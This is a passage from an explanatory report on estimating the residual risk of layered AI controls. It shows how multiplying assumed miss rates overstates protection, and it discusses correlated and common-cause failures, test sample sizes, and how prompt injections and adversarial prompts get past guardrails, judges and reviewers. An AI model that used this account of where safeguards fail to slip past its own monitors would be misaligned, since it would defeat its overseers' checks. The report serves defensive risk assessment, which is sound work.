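# Estimating the residual risk of AI controls without validated effectiveness benchmarks

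## Residual risk and how a risk-reduction factor is calculated

Residual risk is the harm that an organisation still expects after its controls have acted. Risk managers compare it with inherent risk, the harm they would expect without any controls. Both terms predate AI, and organisations that deploy AI systems have adopted them. For example, a bank with a customer chatbot cannot guarantee that the underlying model will never produce harmful output, so it places controls between the model and its customers and tells a risk committee how much risk remains.

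Most such controls are guardrails, automated judges or human reviewers. A guardrail is an automatic filter, rule set or classifier that blocks inputs, outputs or actions as the system runs. An automated judge is a language model used to classify an output or action as harmful or not. A human reviewer reads an output and decides whether to release it. Each control in the sequence is called a layer.

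Estimating how much harm gets past the layers requires knowing how often each layer misses a harmful case. Often nobody has measured this, so people usually assume a plausible miss rate for each layer and multiply the rates together. This is quick and produces a very low estimate of residual risk.

### The rates and a running example

The calculation uses the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, and each layer's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the layer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops or flags. Papers use different names for these rates. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests filters for AI systems that control robots, uses "bypass rate" for the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes and "false positive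 rate" for the share of safe instructions that it wrongly intercepts.

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A company's AI system produces 2,000,000 outputs a month, of which 2,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The company runs three layers of controls in sequence. Its analyst has no test results for any of them and assumes that the guardrail misses 10% of harmful outputs, the judge 20% and the human reviewer 5%.

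| Layer (invented figures) | Harmful outputs arriving | Assumed miss rate | Harmful outputs passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Automated judge | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Human reviewer | 40 | 5% | 2 |

The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001. It equals the base rate here by coincidence. The risk-reduction factor is one divided by the joint miss rate, or 1,000. The analyst's slide for the risk committee reads "1,000-fold reduction, 2 harmful outputs a month".

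This calculation does not include false alarms, although they determine whether people will tolerate the controls. If the guardrail stopped 1% of harmless outputs, it would block almost 20,000 of them a month, along with the 1,800 harmful ones it caught.

### The product rule in current use

Multiplying miss rates is standard practice in some branches of engineering, and recent writing on AI governance has adopted it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, complain that everyone recommends layers without estimating the value of each one. They then state that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it.

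Their worked case is an insurer's document assistant. Against direct prompt injection, where a user types an instruction meant to override the system's own, they assume that the model refuses 60% of attempts, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives 6% of attempts getting through. The same layers stop far fewer indirect injections, where the hostile instruction is inside a document that the system retrieves. The model alone lets through 80%, and adding the input classifier reduces this only to 76%, because it doesn't scan retrieved documents. The output filter reduces it to 42%. An architectural change, in which a second model with no permissions reads the untrusted documents and passes on a summary, reduces it to 4.2%. A single miss rate for "the guardrail" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of attacks.

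Darapaneni and colleagues also simulated 2,000 requests per class of attack, and the results matched the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. The simulation used the same assumed detection rates as the formula, so the match confirms the multiplication but is not evidence for the rates.

The second text, a legal one, is *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). It proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which software checks an AI agent's acts against machine-readable legal instruments before they take effect. It lists seven safeguards, including a rule engine, a semantic evaluator and escalation to a responsible person. Blycha, Myint and colleagues write that if the safeguards fail independently, the probability that an unlawful act passes all of them is the product of the probabilities that it passes each one, and that correlated failure makes the risk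 reduction smaller. They attach no numbers to the safeguards and leave measurement to later simulation work. This restraint matters because assuming independent failures and a 10% miss rate for each safeguard would produce a ten-million-fold reduction without any testing.

Both texts state the independence condition next to the rule, but the invented slide gives the product without the condition. Whether layers do fail independently is a large, separate question.

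### What is missing from the slide

Even if the three assumed miss rates are right and the layers are independent, the slide lacks several things the committee needs to judge the risk.

Residual risk also depends on the base rate, which is the number of harmful outputs the system produces before the guardrail acts. With the same risk-reduction factor of 1,000, 2 harmful outputs a month get through if the system produces 2,000, and 20 get through if it produces 20,000. The base rate is also hard to measure. If the company arrived at 2,000 by counting the outputs its guardrail stopped, it left out the ones the guardrail missed. The true total would be about 2,220 at a 10% miss rate and 4,000 at a 50% miss rate. An error in the miss rate therefore also causes an error in the estimate of inherent risk.

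The factor on the slide also ignores severity, because it counts all harmful outputs equally. Suppose 1,990 of the 2,000 harmful outputs do one unit of harm each and the other ten do 1,000 units each, for a total of 11,990 units. The slide would show the same factor whichever two outputs get through, but the layers would cut the harm about 6,000-fold if both were minor and about sixfold if both were serious.

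Harm can also remain when a control works. *Risk Reduction Factor*, by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of an accident that costs $1,000,000, with an expected loss of $30,000 a year without a safeguard. The safeguard fails one time in ten, and when it works, an accident still costs $50,000. Together, these losses average $4,350 a year, so the safeguard reduces risk by a factor of 6.9, not the 10 that its failure rate alone suggests. The AI equivalent might be a harmful action that a reviewer reverses after an hour, when some of the damage is already done.

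The factor also depends on the share of traffic that reaches each layer. The table above holds only if the human reviewer reads everything that the guardrail and the judge let through, which is nearly two million outputs a month, and no company does this. If the reviewer reads a random 10% of them, the layer's effective miss rate rises from 5% to 90.5%, about 36 harmful outputs get through each month, and the factor falls from 1,000 to 55.

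Reviewers are probably more often sent only the outputs that the judge has flagged, so they never see the 40 harmful outputs that it missed. Of the 160 that the judge caught, the reviewer wrongly clears 5%, or eight, so 48 get through and the risk-reduction factor is about 42. The human layer here reduces false alarms but slightly increases misses, whereas multiplying the three layers' miss rates would count it as a twentyfold reduction in risk.

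Finally, a layer may not be running. If an engineer switches the guardrail off for three days in a 30-day month, the number of harmful outputs that get through that month rises from 2 to nearly 4. If a faulty release routes traffic around all three layers for one day, about 67 harmful outputs get through that day, which is more than would get through in two and a half years if the slide's figure were right.

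Careful evaluators separate out periods when controls are only partly in place. *FIRE* (2026) evaluates guardrails on software experiments connected to live production systems. It uses "guardrails" in a different sense from this report, but the same accounting applies. It treats the 8% of experiments that ran during the rollout, when only some guardrails were in place, as a separate period rather than as "before" or "after".

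A layer can also keep running but no longer behave as it did when tested. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares the false-alarm rates of guardrails with fixed settings before and after the underlying model changes. A guardrail "fails closed" if its rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if it drops to half or less. A miss rate measured before the update may not be accurate afterwards.

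### What a validated benchmark would need

Replacing assumed miss rates with measured ones requires a published benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring method) whose results can stand in for a control's performance in use. Such a benchmark is validated only if it meets five conditions, and existing work shows why each is hard to meet.

The test cases have to represent what the control will meet in use. Test builders often write synthetic cases so that they can control exactly what is wrong with each one. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether the records that AI agents leave behind are good enough for governance, states that its synthetic cases do not estimate how often the faults occur in production. A high failure rate on them shows only that a method is sensitive to a planted gap.

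To be trustworthy, the labels must come from a source other than the kind of tool under test. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) discusses AVClass, a program that sorts malware into families using the labels of antivirus products. Its evaluation drew on reference labels from related antivirus evidence. Its accuracy was substantially lower on MOTIF, a dataset whose labels rest on expert threat reports. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. The same concern applies when a guardrail looks for certain phrases and the labels depend on those phrases.

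The testing has to be blind. A control's developers should not have seen the test cases, the people labeling the cases should not know the control's verdicts, and human reviewers should not know which items are tests.

Other teams have to be able to replicate the result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks for language models at every stage from the dataset to the final averaging, and found 34 of 120 possible combinations of benchmark and fault. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) applied a sequence of validity checks to ten benchmark results, and none met its standard for confirmatory evidence. Three failed the first check, and another three relied on scoring programs that nobody had validated externally. The audit's own code had seven faults, including one introduced while repairing another.

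The last condition is evidence that controls with better benchmark scores let less harm through once deployed. Benchmark builders seem to test this condition least. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviewed 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering and concluded that benchmarks are "rarely validated against the deployment outcomes" they are supposed to represent. Those benchmarks measure how useful AI systems are, but there is no obvious reason why benchmarks for controls would be better validated.

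A search in late 2026 found no benchmark for AI controls that meets all five conditions, though it may have missed one. Partial benchmarks do exist. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, for instance, runs every guardrail on the same underlying agent with the same attacks, which is a sensible way to compare guardrails. But its bypass rates were measured only for those attacks on that agent. A company that used one of those rates in its own calculation would be assuming that the rate applies to its own system, though that assumption would be better informed than the analyst's 10%.

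### How an illustrative rate loses its label

The analyst in the running example knew that the three rates were chosen to illustrate the calculation. By the time the result reaches the company's risk register (its standing list of risks and their ratings), there may be nobody who knows this.

An assumed figure probably comes to be treated as established through routine copying. The analyst's worksheet marks each rate "assumed", but the slide has room only for the result, so the inputs are left out along with that label. A clerk then enters "2 per month" in the risk register, which has a field for residual risk but perhaps none for where the number came from. A year later, another analyst needs a starting figure, finds this one and cites the register as the source. Nobody has lied, and the round number 1,000 may even have gained some authority from being repeated. This account is a reconstruction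 based on how such documents work, and no published study appears to follow an AI figure through all these steps.

Darapaneni and colleagues caption their chart of falling attack rates "Illustrative, not empirical". Later in the same chapter, they describe checks that a system should pass before release. One requires the system's residual rates under test attacks to fall below the chart's "declared limits", but doesn't repeat the caption's warning. The check would therefore compare real measurements with a threshold based on invented parameters.

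A fuller example comes from the fuel industry. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, operators of similar sites sent the safety regulator studies of how likely their tanks were to overflow. The studies used layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initial error by the failure probability of each safeguard. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies. The most common problem, present in all 15, was that the analysts took failure rates from the tables of a technical standard without sufficient justification. The standard gave those values as suggested ranges, to be justified for each site. The studies usually assigned a failure probability of 0.1 each to alarm equipment and the operators who respond to it, and one study multiplied 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1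 to get 0.001, the same thousandfold factor as on the invented slide.

In another study, analysts estimated how often a ship would arrive with more ethanol than its papers state without anyone noticing. They multiplied 14 deliveries a year by probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1 for three human errors, taking the first two straight from the standard's table, and got one such event in roughly 700,000 years. Chambers and colleagues judged the error frequencies too low and doubted that the errors were as independent as the multiplication required. They worked only from the documents the companies had submitted, and they acknowledge that some of their comments may be wrong for a particular site.

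Studies that used borrowed numbers did not always conclude that the existing protection was good enough. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement protection system built to the standard. Three, including the one with the 700,000-year delivery error, concluded that the existing equipment already met the target.

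## When miss rates can be multiplied

Each of the analyst's three miss rates describes how a layer performs on harmful outputs in general, but in the running example only the guardrail receives that full range. The judge has to catch those the guardrail missed, and the human reviewer has to catch those both missed. If the missed outputs are harder to recognise than the average harmful output, multiplying the three rates underestimates the combined miss rate.

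### The exact formula

A layer's conditional miss rate is its miss rate on the cases that the earlier layers have already missed. The joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate times the conditional miss rate of each later layer:

joint miss rate = (guardrail's miss rate) × (judge's miss rate on what the guardrail missed) × (reviewer's miss rate on what both missed)

This formula needs no assumption about the layers, because it only counts the harmful outputs left after each step. The slide used the special case in which each layer's conditional miss rate equals its stand-alone miss rate. Statisticians call this independence, which here means that the judge is equally likely to miss an output whether or not the guardrail missed it.

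Two layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if their misses are independent among harmful outputs. Two good layers both pass nearly all harmless outputs and stop most harmful ones, so their verdicts can correlate strongly across all traffic even if their misses are independent. A team that compares verdicts on all 2,000,000 outputs therefore learns little about the joint miss rate.

Random sampling is independent of the judge's misses because it selects outputs regardless of how hard they are to assess. In the earlier example, where a reviewer reads a random 10% of outputs, the company can safely multiply the judge's miss rate by the 90% that the reviewer never reads. It can't safely multiply by the reviewer's 5% miss rate as well, because reviewers may tend to miss the same difficult outputs as the judge.

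### Correlation between two layers

For two layers, a single number can express the departure from independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply a standard statistical identity to AI safeguards:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' stand-alone miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from scoring each harmful case 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. The covariance of the two layers' scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the product of the scores' standard deviations, and a score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives the formula.

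The guardrail misses 10% of harmful outputs and the judge misses 20%, so their joint miss rate is 2% + (12% × ρ). If ρ is zero, 40 of the 2,000 harmful outputs get past both layers, as the slide assumed. If ρ is only 0.1, 64 do.

The two layers cannot jointly miss more than the 10% that the guardrail misses, so ρ cannot exceed 0.67 here. At that value, the judge catches nothing that the guardrail missed. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, so a reader can't directly compare ρ values from different pairs of layers.

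A small correlation also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual layers miss less. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, a ρ of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%, not quite double. If they each miss 1%, the same ρ raises it from 0.01% to 0.109%, a nearly elevenfold increase, and the risk-reduction factor falls from 10,000 to about 900. Very large claimed factors therefore depend most on the assumption that the layers are independent, which nobody has checked.

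Even when misses are positively correlated, a second layer reduces risk if it catches anything that the first one missed. But Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the identity describes two layers judging the same input side by side, whereas deployed layers usually run in sequence, and an earlier layer may alter the input a later one receives. For example, a guardrail that redacts part of a document could remove the words that would have led the judge to flag it. Measuring the conditional miss rate on the running system accounts for such effects.

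### What the three rates guarantee

Suppose we know the three miss rates exactly but not how the misses overlap. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the reviewer's rate, which is the smallest of the three, because any output that gets past all three layers has got past the reviewer. It can be as low as zero, because there may be no output that all three layers miss.

In the running example, the joint miss rate is therefore between 0 and 5%, or 0 to 100 harmful outputs a month. The three rates alone guarantee only a 20-fold reduction, which the reviewer would provide without the other layers. The slide's 1,000-fold reduction is 50 times larger, and that difference comes entirely from assuming independence.

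Adding a layer improves this guarantee only if the new layer has a lower miss rate than all the others. Without independence, the seven safeguards in the previous section guarantee only a tenfold reduction instead of a ten-million-fold one.

Testing layers together narrows the range. If the company ran its guardrail and judge on the same harmful cases and found that 3% got past both, the joint miss rate of all three layers could not exceed 3%, no matter how the reviewer performed. The guaranteed factor would rise from 20 to 33.

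### When some cases are hard for every layer

The most likely reason that controls miss the same outputs is that some harmful outputs are hard for any control to recognise. An output may be in a language that few people at the company read, or its harm may appear only when someone puts several innocuous messages together.

Suppose that 10% of the harmful outputs in the running example are hard in this way and the rest are easy. The guardrail misses 3% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones, the judge misses 12% and 92%, and the reviewer misses 1% and 41%. These figures are also invented. The overall miss rates are still 10%, 20% and 5%. Suppose too that the layers miss cases independently within each group.

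| Stage (invented figures) | Easy outputs left | Hard outputs left | Total left | Layer's miss rate on what reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any control | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | – |
| After the guardrail | 54 | 146 | 200 | 10% |
| After the judge | 6.5 | 134.3 | 140.8 | 70% |
| After the reviewer | 0.06 | 55.07 | 55.1 | 39% |

About 55 harmful outputs get through each month, compared with the 2 predicted by multiplying the stand-alone miss rates. The joint miss rate is about 2.8%, which gives a risk-reduction factor of 36. Each layer catches most of the easy outputs, so the next layer receives a harder mix. Hard outputs are 10% of what reaches the guardrail, 73% of what reaches the judge and 95% of what reaches the reviewer. The judge therefore misses 70% of the harmful outputs it receives, although its stand-alone miss rate is 20%.

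Testing each layer separately would not reveal this. Accurate tests of the three layers on representative cases would return miss rates of 10%, 20% and 5%. The analyst could then change "assumed" to "measured" on the worksheet, but the combined miss rate would still be wrong by a factor of 28.

Product development could widen the gap. If engineers improved all three layers until they never missed an easy case, the average miss rates would fall to 7.3%, 9.2% and 4.1%, and the multiplied factor on the slide would rise from 1,000 to about 3,600. The true factor would stay at 36, because nearly all the outputs that got through were hard ones.

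The size of the gap depends on how much harder the hard outputs are to catch. If the guardrail misses 8% of easy and 28% of hard outputs, the judge 18% and 38%, and the reviewer 4% and 14%, the averages are again 10%, 20% and 5%, but about 4 harmful outputs get through and the factor is roughly 500. A committee that knows only the averages cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

Even a complete set of pairwise correlations does not determine the joint miss rate of three or more layers, so the overlap of all the layers has to be measured separately. In the steep example, ρ is 0.42 for the guardrail and the judge, 0.39 for the guardrail and the reviewer, and 0.33 for the judge and the reviewer. A calculation that uses these three correlations and assumes no further three-way overlap gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, less than half the true rate.

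### Where the difficulty model comes from

Software engineers worked out this problem in the 1980s, when they considered N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. They hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, as worn-out hardware components roughly do.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably mistaken. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programmers whose version would fail on x, which makes it a measure of how difficult the input is. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

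probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure probability of one version. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is constant. Versions drawn from this population therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, ignoring inputs that never occur.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Independence would then give a 0.25 probability that both land tails, but the actual probability is 0.26. The tosses don't influence each other, so the excess comes only from the condition they share. Similarly, two programming teams that never communicate can still produce programs that tend to fail together.

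Hardly any data existed, so Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the possible effect with an assumed distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version. Five versions with a majority vote then fail about 100 times less often than one version, but the independence formula predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of the 5 that the formula predicts. These results are for a majority vote, whereas a harmful output gets through a stack of AI controls only if every layer misses it. The formula for two versions still carries over directly, because both have to fail in that case.

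Unlike those programs, a phrase filter, a language model and a human reviewer are not random picks from one population, so inputs that are hard for one may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. They found that using different methods lowers the probability of joint failure. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance in the formula. Because a covariance can be negative, joint failure can in theory be less likely than it would be if the versions failed independently.

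In another hypothetical case, 10% of harmful outputs answer requests written in a cipher. A guardrail that reads only the request misses 73% of these outputs and 3% of the others. A judge that reads the plain-text answer misses 2% of the cipher cases and 22% of the others. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but about 15 harmful outputs a month get past both layers, fewer than the 40 expected from multiplying the rates.

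This is the best argument for combining different kinds of control, and an organisation might reasonably use it when choosing layers, but it doesn't justify a number. The layers have to be weak on different cases, and layers with quite different designs may still be weak on the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that guides to stacking AI defences usually infer that mistakes are uncorrelated because the mechanisms are dissimilar, and that the literature had not measured the correlation for any pair of safeguards.

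### An experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee's argument was theoretical. The best-known experimental test is described in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

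Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Their reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

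Their counts for pairs of programs include an even more striking case. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests and one Irvine program on 936. Independent programs with those failure rates would be expected to fail together less than once in a million tests. These two failed together 323 times, so the Irvine program failed every test that the Virginia program failed and would have been worthless as its backup. This pair is an extreme case picked in hindsight, and many other pairs never failed together. But it shows that the worst case the bounds allow, in which a second layer adds nothing, can occur between programs written by strangers in different states.

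The shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Experience did not prevent such errors, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

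Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend beyond the application they tested. Their programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) wrote in a review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that the assumption of independence had been shown to be untenable. They also report clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

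A company cannot easily confirm by testing that its control layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low, because the joint failures that would disprove it are too rare to observe in any feasible test. Most AI controls have far less demanding targets, so testing several layers together is more practical for them.

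### Common causes and the beta factor

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to difficult cases. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe common-cause failures as events in which several failures share one cause, and warn that they can cancel the benefit of redundancy. In an AI system, a bad update might degrade a model that both the guardrail and the judge run on. A logging fault might cut long outputs short, so that neither the judge nor the reviewer sees the end. A mistake in the written policy would mislead every layer that applies it.

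Safety engineers often represent such causes with a beta factor, written β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling all the components at once. The model treats the other failures as independent. For n identical layers with miss rate p,

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% and β is zero, the joint miss rate is 0.1%. If β is 10%, the joint miss rate is about 1.07%, and the risk-reduction factor falls from 1,000 to 93. Adding more layers shrinks only the second term of the formula, so it cannot raise the factor above 100. The company would gain almost nothing from a fourth layer and would do better to look for the shared cause.

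The three layers in the running example are not identical, so the formula needs adapting. A simple way is to assume that common causes account for 10% of the misses by the reviewer, whose miss rate is the lowest of the three. Common causes would then make all three layers fail together on 0.5% of harmful outputs, and the joint miss rate would be about 0.6%. About 12 harmful outputs would get through each month, a reduction of roughly 170-fold. Like the miss rates, this β is only illustrative. The nuclear industry, which led the development of these methods from the 1970s, estimates such parameters from records of equipment failures at many plants, but a company with a new guardrail probably has no comparable records.

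Some common causes are easier to quantify. The one-day faulty release described earlier bypasses all three layers, so that month's risk-reduction factor can be at most 30, even if the layers work perfectly on the other 29 days.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

All these calculations treat the mix of cases as fixed. The mix may be roughly fixed for accidental harm, such as a chatbot giving careless medical advice, because ordinary users don't seek out the questions that its controls handle worst. But an attacker looks for cases that every layer misses.

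In the steep example above, suppose that attackers learn to recognise the hard cases and raise the share of harmful outputs that are hard from 10% to 20%, while the monthly total stays at 2,000. About 110 harmful outputs then get through, and the reduction factor falls from 36 to 18, below the 20-fold reduction that the three original miss rates seemed to guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds because the average miss rates have changed, with the reviewer's now at 9%.

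If attackers send only hard cases, 27.5% get through. An attacker who tries ten different hard cases has about a 96% chance of at least one success if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Because the example assumes independent misses within each group, the correlation ρ between the guardrail and the judge falls from 0.42 to zero among these cases, even though the joint miss rate rises tenfold. A low ρ is therefore not evidence of safety when the miss rates have also changed. If an attacker finds one prompt that always gets past every layer and keeps sending it, every miss rate is 100% and ρ is undefined, since the layers' results no longer vary.

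An estimate of ρ is thus specific to a set of attacks, and its meaning also depends on how researchers collect them. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements. Researchers can attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, to learn whether the same kinds of harmful request can get past each one. They can give both safeguards the same prompts, which yields the ρ in the identity. Or they can attack the whole stack, which shows what a deployer faces. None of these results determines the others. For instance, two safeguards might each be easy to defeat, but only with prompts that the other would catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that diversity depends jointly on the stack, the adversary and the protected AI model.

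In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

According to the proof, some prompt will get past the guardrails, but the proof doesn't show how to find it, how common such prompts are or how often attackers will succeed, so it doesn't help an analyst estimate a miss rate. The theorem would hold for a stack that misses one attack in three and for one that misses one in a trillion. The informal conclusion can apply only to guardrails that leave the system usable, because a filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through. Vassilev recommends continually searching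 for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly. He aims to make a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford, but the theorem doesn't give that cost for any particular system.

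## How many test cases a claimed miss rate needs

If the company tested its three layers, it could replace the analyst's assumed miss rates with measured ones. But a measured rate is uncertain too, especially when the test is small. Suppose a guardrail misses 9 of 52 harmful test cases, a miss rate of 17%. Another 52 cases of the same kind would probably give a different count, so the true rate may be well above or below 17%.

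### The interval around a measured rate

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is a range of true miss rates that fit the result. It assumes that every case has the same chance of a miss and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. For 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. If the true rate were 8.2%, a test of 52 cases would produce 9 or more misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were 30.3%, the test would produce 9 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

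The result therefore fits the analyst's assumed 10%, but also a rate three times as high. Even if the other two assumed rates were right and the layers were independent, the risk-reduction factor could be from 330 to about 1,200. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. With 36 misses in 208 cases, the interval would still run from roughly 12% to 23%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for wrong labels or for test cases that are easier than real ones. It also requires independent cases, so 52 rewordings of one prompt can't be counted as 52 cases.

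### When a test finds no misses

If a layer has a true miss rate p, the probability that it catches all n harmful cases in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if a test of n harmful cases finds no misses, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

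The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on the side of a higher miss rate, whereas the interval above splits it between its two ends. The same reasoning gives the number of cases needed when a test finds one or two misses.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Harmful cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
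| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A claim that the human reviewer misses less than 5% of harmful cases therefore needs a test of about 60 such cases with no misses. A layer passes this test reliably only if its true miss rate is far below the claimed rate. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at least one of 59 cases 45% of the time. A reviewer with a true rate of exactly 5%, as the slide assumes, would pass about one time in 20.

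When a test reveals a miss, engineers may fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

To support the slide's joint miss rate of 0.1%, the company would have to run about 3,000 harmful cases through the whole stack without one getting past all three layers. This test measures the joint miss rate directly, so the result doesn't depend on the layers being independent. The reviewer would have to judge only the harmful cases that the guardrail and the judge both miss, which would be about 60 of the 3,000 if the slide is right and about 210 in the earlier example with very hard cases. The reviewer would also need harmless outputs mixed in, so that the test cases don't stand out. It would probably take more work than the review to collect and label 3,000 different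 harmful cases, which is more than the company's system produces in a month. Finding them by sampling live traffic would mean checking about three million outputs.

A smaller test of the whole stack is still worth running. If none of 300 harmful cases got past all three controls, the company could claim a 100-fold reduction at 95% confidence. The controls' separate miss rates, even if known exactly, guarantee only a 20-fold reduction.

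### How uncertainty carries through a product

Suppose instead that the company tests each layer separately on 50 harmful cases, and each layer misses the number expected from the slide's figures. For the reviewer, that number is 2.5, rounded up to 3 here.

| Layer (invented figures) | Misses in 50 cases | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 5 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
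| Automated judge | 10 | 20% | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| Human reviewer | 3 | 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |

The measured miss rates multiply to 0.12%, a risk-reduction factor of 833. If the reviewer had missed two cases instead of three, the factor would be 1,250, so a single case in one of the three tests can change the result by 50%.

The simplest way to combine the three intervals is to multiply their upper ends together, and then their lower ends. This gives a factor between 82 and about 24,000, or between 24 harmful outputs a month and one a year. The range is wider than necessary, because all three true rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that combining limits from the rule of three gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

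A simulation avoids this. It draws a plausible miss rate for each layer, given that layer's test result, multiplies the three, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the simulation treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the tests, the middle 95% of the resulting factors runs from about 190 to 3,000. The company should then expect between 0.7 and 11 harmful outputs a month, rather than the 2 given on the slide. With 500 cases per layer and the slide's miss rates, the range of factors narrows to about 600 to 1,600.

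All these ranges depend on the assumption that the layers miss cases independently. In the earlier example with very hard cases, the true factor was 36 with the slide's three miss rates, which is outside every range. Testing each layer on more cases would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

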